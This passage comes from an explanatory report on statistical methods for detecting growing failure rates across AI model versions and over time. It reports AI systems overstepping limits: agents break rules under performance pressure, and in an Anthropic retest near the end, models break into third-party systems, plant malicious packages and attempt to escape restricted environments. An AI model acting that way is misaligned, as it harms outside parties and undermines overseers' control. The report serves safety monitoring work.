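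| MaxSPRT | Counts, a known baseline and a planned end | Week 9 in the example | A wrong baseline looks like a change in risk |
| Anytime-valid test | Counts and a baseline or comparison group | Week 13 in the example | Slow for modest rises, and invalid if failures are dependent |
| Time-between-failures chart | Exposure at each failure and a baseline | As soon as enough failures occur | Late discoveries change the gaps |

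For a new release, a randomized canary test is the best choice if the developer can run one, because it needs no historical baseline. A CUSUM chart suits continuous monitoring, where an occasional false alarm is acceptable. If the baseline changes with traffic, the developer has to recalculate the expected count each week. Comparing successive model versions on a fixed test requires different trend tests.

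### Watching many categories at once

A developer with 20 categories of failure may run a CUSUM chart for each. If each chart has a baseline of 1 failure a week and a limit of 5, it raises a false alarm about every 250 weeks, but the 20 charts together raise one about every 12 weeks. To reduce the combined rate to one false alarm every 250 weeks, the developer would have to raise each limit to about 9.3. A doubling in one category would then take about 17 weeks to detect instead of 9.

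For tests with a 5% error rate, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% by the number of categories. With 20 categories, each needs a probability of 0.0025 or less. In the two-month comparison with 10 failures, a split of 1 then 9 would no longer pass, and only 0 then 10 would. The correction works even if the categories rise and fall together. For anytime-valid tests, the developer multiplies the threshold by the number of categories, so with 20 categories a threshold of 20 becomes 400.

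A Bonferroni correction makes each category's monitor less sensitive, but pooling the categories can reduce sensitivity more. Li simulated a mild decline in quality confined to one topic. A single monitor for all topics did not detect it at any of the three sampling rates tested, but separate monitors with the correction did.

The developer can also divide the 5% unequally. A category such as help with biological weapons might get 2%, with the other 19 sharing the remaining 3%. This makes the alarm more sensitive where a missed signal would do the most harm.

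Another approach is to limit the share of alarms that are false, known as the false discovery rate. In the Benjamini–Hochberg method, the analyst ranks the p-values of *K* tests from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/*K*, and counts that test and all those ranked before it as alarms. If the three smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006, all three pass, whereas only the first passes Bonferroni's correction. This method suits a team that can check several suspected problems with little effort and can tolerate some false alarms.

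### Three infrastructure faults at Anthropic

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three overlapping faults had made some of its Claude models give worse answers since early August. The first was a routing error that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. The second sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or caused obvious errors in code. The third was a compiler bug that could make a model drop the most probable next word.

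After a load-balancing change on August 29, the share of Sonnet 4 requests with the routing error grew from about 0.8% to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. In its first public notice, which Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic said only that the fault affected "a small percentage" of requests and that the impact had increased.

The failure rate in this incident depended on the platform and on whether users or requests were counted. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. An average across platforms would have understated the problem for Anthropic's direct customers.

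If Anthropic had been counting misrouted requests, it wouldn't have needed sophisticated statistics. In a sample of 1,000 requests, it would have expected 8 misrouted ones at the start and 160 during the worst hour. But the company was looking for the effects on answers, which were much harder to see.

A small fault is hard to detect when some normal answers are also poor. Suppose, as an invented example, that a monitor grades 1,000 answers a day, and that 1% of normal answers and 10% of misrouted ones are poor. Without the fault, the monitor finds an average of 10 poor answers a day. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, it finds 10.7, a difference that would take months to establish. With 16% misrouted, it finds 24. A CUSUM chart tuned to detect 20 a day, with a limit of 15, would usually detect that increase within two or three days and would almost never give a false alarm. Good statistics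 would have helped detect the growth in late August, but not the misrouting in the weeks before it.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases. It says that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so no single cause was clear from the complaints. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff didn't immediately connect the increase to the load-balancing change.

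The company responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters, a symptom that software can count easily.

Similar problems returned in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces new complaints to three product changes, which affected different groups of users on different schedules. At first, the company again found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its evaluations didn't reproduce the problems. One change was an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran broader evaluations with and without individual lines of its instructions. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction to keep answers short.

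## Detecting growth across successive model versions

The four versions of the chatbot in the opening example had 0, 1, 2 and 5 failures in 20,000 runs each, and all four rates round to 0.0%. A developer comparing only the last two versions can apply the exact two-count test to the seven failures from those versions. If both had the same failure rate, the chance of five or more of the seven coming from version 4 would be (21 + 7 + 1)/128, or 0.23, which is weak evidence of growth.

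An exact trend test extends this method to all four counts. If the failure rate had never changed, each of the eight failures would have been equally likely to come from any of the four versions, giving 4⁸, or 65,536, equally likely assignments.

The analyst next gives each failure a score for how far back it happened: 0 for version 4, 1 for version 3, 2 for version 2 and 3 for version 1. The chatbot's total score is (5 × 0) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 4. Low totals mean that the failures are concentrated in later versions, so the last step is to count the assignments that score 4 or less:

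| Total score | Ways to assign the eight failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 36 |
| 3 | 120 |
| 4 | 322 |
| 4 or less | 487 |

For example, a total of 2 requires either two failures in version 3 (28 ways) or one in version 2 (8 ways), with the rest in version 4. The one-sided probability is 487/65,536, or 0.0074. If the failure rate were constant, about one series in 135 would have failures concentrated at least this heavily in the later versions. The two-sided probability is 0.015. Unequal numbers of runs would change these probabilities, as in the two-count test.

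### What a low probability leaves open

If a developer tracks 200 categories of failure, each with eight failures and no real trend, one or two should have a p-value of 0.0074 or lower by chance (200 × 0.0074 = 1.5). With a Bonferroni correction for 200 tests, a category would pass only if all eight failures came from version 4, or if seven did and the other came from version 3.

Clustered failures weaken the evidence too. If all five failures in version 4 came from the same prompt and the developer counted them as one, the probability would rise to 0.26.

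A low probability also doesn't mean that the rate rose steadily. Counts of 1, 0, 1 and 6 suggest a sudden jump in the last version, but they have the same total score as 0, 1, 2 and 5, and so the same probability. According to *Tests of trend between disease outcomes and ordinal covariates*, popular trend tests may not test for a steady rise. The developer should look at the counts as well as the test result.

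### Why versions are harder to compare than weeks

A year of weekly monitoring gives 52 counts, but a developer might release only four or five versions in that time, at irregular intervals. Outside testers may have even fewer data points. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it sometimes measures a model long after release or skips it.

Uneven gaps between releases are the easiest of these problems to handle, because the analyst can score versions by release date instead of by number. *Armitage's trend test for genome-wide association analysis* notes that the choice of scores affects a trend test's power but not its validity. If the chatbot's four versions came out with gaps of six months, one month and one month, the probability would be 0.0065, compared with 0.0076 for gaps of one, one and six months. The analyst should still choose the scores before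 seeing the counts.

Changes to the test are more serious. Between two versions, a developer may rewrite the prompts, replace the AI model that grades the answers and add safeguards around the chatbot. A stricter safeguard can lower the failure rate even if the underlying model has become worse. Testing each version with and without its safeguards separates their effect from changes in the model.

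The failure rate also need not change smoothly, because a new version comes from new training, which can improve one behaviour and damage another. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 simulated work tasks. The tasks, each worded in two ways, put agents under pressure to break rules to meet a performance target. The share of runs with serious violations fell in five families and rose in four.

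Only two of the nine changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. The rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. The average over all nine families barely changed, from 31.5% to 32.8%. The tasks are a stress test, so these rates don't indicate how often the agents break rules in ordinary work.

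Different tests can show opposite trends across model versions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found that newer ones generally had fewer violations, with a consistent decline among Claude and GPT models. But *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which compared eight releases in two phases, found that attacks became more successful against both families. For GPT models, the increase came from prompts that included images, while text-only attacks became slightly less successful. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a trend found on one test holds for other kinds of failure.

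### Comparing versions on identical inputs

If a developer runs two versions on the same prompts, it can compare them prompt by prompt. In this invented example, each version fails on 40 of 20,000 prompts:

| | New version fails | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 10 | 30 |
| Old version passes | 30 | 19,930 |

Both versions fail on 40 prompts, but 30 of the new version's failures are on prompts that the old version handled correctly. If those 30 prompts concern medical advice and the 30 that the new version fixed concern formatting, the new version is much more dangerous.

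McNemar's test (1947) uses only the prompts whose results differ between the two versions. If the overall failure rate hasn't changed, each of these prompts is as likely to be newly failing as newly passing, so the developer can treat them like coin tosses. Here the split is 30 to 30, so the test correctly finds no growth in the total, but someone still has to read the 30 new failures.

The test detects growth in the total much better than a comparison of two separate samples does. Suppose the old version fails on 40 prompts and the new version fails on 52, including 38 that the old version also failed. Then 14 prompts newly fail and 2 newly pass. The chance of at least 14 heads in 16 coin tosses is 137/65,536, or about 0.002. If the developer had used different prompts for each version, totals of 40 and 52 would have given a probability of about 0.13.

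Statisticians disagree about which form of the test to use when few results change. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* argues against the exact form because it misses too many real differences. In one of its examples, 2 of 21 patients had overreactive airways before a stem cell transplant and 8 had them afterwards. The exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.070. The paper recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.039. Only the exact test guarantees a limit on false alarms, so a developer should choose between them before testing.

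A model's scores can change between runs even when the model stays the same. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran a Llama model twice on 25,282 questions with the same settings, and 1.3% of the scores changed. When they changed only the hardware or the software that ran the model, up to 2.8% changed. These changes come from rounding errors in the model's arithmetic, which can lead it to a different answer. A developer can measure this background variation by running the old version twice and comparing the results.

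The researchers then tested copies of the model that were compressed to use less memory. One copy changed 8.7% of the scores with no loss of accuracy, while another changed 9.0% and was 0.79 percentage points less accurate. The second copy newly failed roughly 1,240 questions and newly passed 1,040, a difference that chance would produce about twice in 100,000 tests. Both copies changed almost the same number of results, so only the direction of the changes showed which copy was worse.

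Kübler and colleagues also recommend saving time by removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. They identified almost half of a large benchmark as removable, but those questions included 14% of the ones whose results changed in one compressed model. Removing questions is even riskier when testing for rare failures, because nearly every prompt has always passed and a new kind of failure can appear on any of them.

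### New failures behind better averages

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Accuracy rose from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% for Qwen 3, but only because the newer model was reliably better on more questions (15.3%) than it was reliably worse on (12.7%). From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points even though the newer model was reliably worse on 10.3% of questions. The overall scores did not show that Llama had declined in physics and Qwen in law.

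Some of these changes are probably due to chance. Cacioli used the same margin of error for every question, so a rise from five correct answers out of ten to seven counted as reliable. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten attempts will differ by at least two about half the time. But most of the changes were much larger. Among the questions that changed for Qwen, the median shift was nine answers out of ten.

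In the same study, Cacioli compared the repeated runs of the Llama models with one run per question. The single runs showed no change on 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes they did show were not reliable.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call a newly failing item a negative flip and calculate the negative flip rate as a share of the items the old model got right. In their five main comparisons on a set of 164 programming problems, the older models solved between 43 and 125 of the problems included in the analysis, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of those. None of the warning signs Sheng and Lu tested, such as low confidence in the new model's answer, predicted negative flips best for every task and update, so a developer can't count on testing only the prompts that look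 risky.

These studies used small open models and mostly measured wrong answers, which are far more common than severe safety failures. Their percentages don't apply to rare failures, but gains and losses can cancel out however rare the failures are.

### Bridging between tests

Developers have good reasons to change a test, such as removing faulty prompts or covering new risks. To keep old and new results comparable, they can build a bridge by running at least one old version on the new test. Suppose the chatbot's developer switches to harder prompts before releasing version 4:

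| | Failures on old test | Failures on new test |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0 | Not run |
| Version 2 | 1 | Not run |
| Version 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Version 4 | Not run | 5 |

Without the rerun of version 3, the published series would again be 0, 1, 2 and 5, with the same probability of 0.0074. The rerun shows that version 4 did about as well as version 3 on the harder prompts, so the jump from 2 to 5 is not evidence of growth.

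A change of grader requires a different way to link old results to new ones. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept the grading instructions fixed and changed only the AI model that rated how relevant a passage was to a search query. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with human ratings fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one dataset. With a different set of instructions, the same replacement raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. Llama 3.1 agreed with people more often overall than Llama 3 did, but got 6.7% of cases wrong that Llama 3 had got right.

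If a developer has stored every version's raw answers, not just the scores, a new grader can score them all again, and any difference between versions will then come from the answers. But regrading can't show how an old version would have answered a new prompt, so the developer also needs to keep the old versions or include a fixed subset of prompts in every test.

A small fixed subset of prompts can easily miss rare failures. At a failure rate of 0.005%, a subset of 5,000 prompts would produce a failure only about a fifth of the time. Including many prompts on which earlier versions came close to failing makes rare failures easier to detect, but the subset's failure rate is then a poor estimate of the overall rate.

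METR linked the old and new versions of its test for the time horizon, a measure of AI capability defined as the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new software. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It also ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software, and found that the software explained relatively little of the change in the estimates.

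With the new tasks, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The horizon's estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the two figures were based on only partly overlapping sets of models. Even with careful bridging, the estimated speed of growth depended on which tasks the test included.

### Anthropic's retest of eight models

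After its models attacked real computer systems, Anthropic simulated the situation. The model had to retrieve a secret in a hacking exercise, but the only solution lay outside the systems it was allowed to attack. In its September 2026 assessment, the company reported how often eight models took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or planting a malicious software package. It also tested whether the models would try to break out of a restricted environment when they couldn't finish a task inside it.

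| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rate of harmful actions fell from about 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, a drop far too large to be chance in 150 runs. But the trend depends on the starting point, because the rate rose modestly if the series begins with Opus 4.6. Attempted escapes mostly declined over the whole period.

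The retest also showed that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about twice as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not see this increase at the time because it had never run an exercise of this kind before releasing a model. It could tell that Mythos 5 was unusual only by testing the older models afterwards.

Anthropic cautions that the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an AI auditor created each simulation and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. The company doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use, and it doubts that the test ranks the models precisely. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 did, and were less likely to do severe harm when they reached it.

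Another reason for caution is that Anthropic designed the exercise around known incidents, the worst of which involved Mythos 5. A test built from one model's failures tends to make that model look worse than its successors, which may have different weaknesses. The same applies to a new test of biased reasoning that Anthropic ran on models back to the Claude 4 series. Its 12 scenarios had already drawn biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other released models. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), Mythos 5 averaged about 4 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, averaged about 2.4, so this behaviour didn't improve steadily either.

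### Pooling versions and categories

When each version has few failures, an analyst may want to estimate failure rates for all versions and categories together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchical Bayesian model, developed at the UK's AI Security Institute, that can apply partial pooling to both at once. The analyst has to supply a prior, a statement of which values seemed plausible before the test.

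Comparing model versions can work well with little data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods that ignore how test results are grouped can produce false differences between models. In a simulated example from *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), a standard interval missed a real difference between two models because one of the three tasks had few questions. Prior information reduced the noise from that task.

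But the prior can also hide growth. Versions 1 to 3 of the chatbot had 3 failures in 60,000 runs, a rate of 0.005%. If the prior gives this rate the weight of 200,000 runs, the estimate for version 4 is (5 + 10)/220,000, or 0.007%, although the measured rate is 5/20,000, or 0.025%. With a weight of only 20,000 runs, the estimate is 0.015%. The three earlier counts of 0, 1 and 2 give little information about how much versions usually differ, so the analyst's prior assumptions largely determine this weight.

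A prior can just as easily produce estimates of growth that the data don't support. Suppose all four versions had no failures, but the analyst chose a prior that strongly favors the rate doubling with each release. The estimates will then roughly double from version to version. Pooling across categories can have a similar effect. If failure rates have tripled in 19 categories, the model may estimate a rise in the twentieth, even if nobody has seen a failure there.

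METR found a distortion of this kind in its time horizon estimates. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a penalty in the calculation that favoured shallow curves, much as a prior would. The penalty exaggerated growth by raising the estimates for strong models and lowering those for weak ones. Removing it in March 2026 cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

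Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a prior gives analysts some freedom, but they also see an advantage in having to state assumptions openly. A developer can test these assumptions by repeating the analysis with one prior that favors no growth and another that allows for rapid growth. If the conclusion changes, there is too little data to settle the question, and the developer should publish the raw counts alongside both results.

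### Retired models and leaked test items

Long series of comparable tests may be impractical. Companies withdraw old models, and test questions leak onto the internet, where new models can learn the answers during training. A leak could hide a growing failure rate by making a new version look better than it is.

METR's experience partly supports this. Some of the 19 models it didn't re-estimate were no longer available, and others would have needed major changes to the testing software. But it ran two models, including o1-preview, on the new tasks before their developers withdrew them. Developers can keep the weights of their own retired models for retesting, but outside testers depend on advance notice or continued access.

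Keeping test items private reduces the risk of leaks, and a small public set can help detect them. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving these out changed the time horizon by no more than 10% for most models, but reduced Claude Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to 7. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop comes mainly from a few tasks at which the model is especially good. A gap between public and private results is therefore worth investigating but doesn't prove there was a leak.

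Rare failures are harder to track across versions because each comparison between versions adds uncertainty. If a comparison rests on 10 failures in each version, the ratio of their failure rates is uncertain by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. Over a chain of four such comparisons, the uncertainty grows to a factor of almost six, so a threefold rise from the first version to the last could easily go undetected.

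The objection is therefore convincing for long series of rare failures, but a developer deciding whether to release a new version mainly needs to know whether it is worse than the current one. The developer has both versions at that point and can run them on the same private prompts with the same grader. Including an older version in each comparison would help catch a slow rise that is too small to see between consecutive releases.
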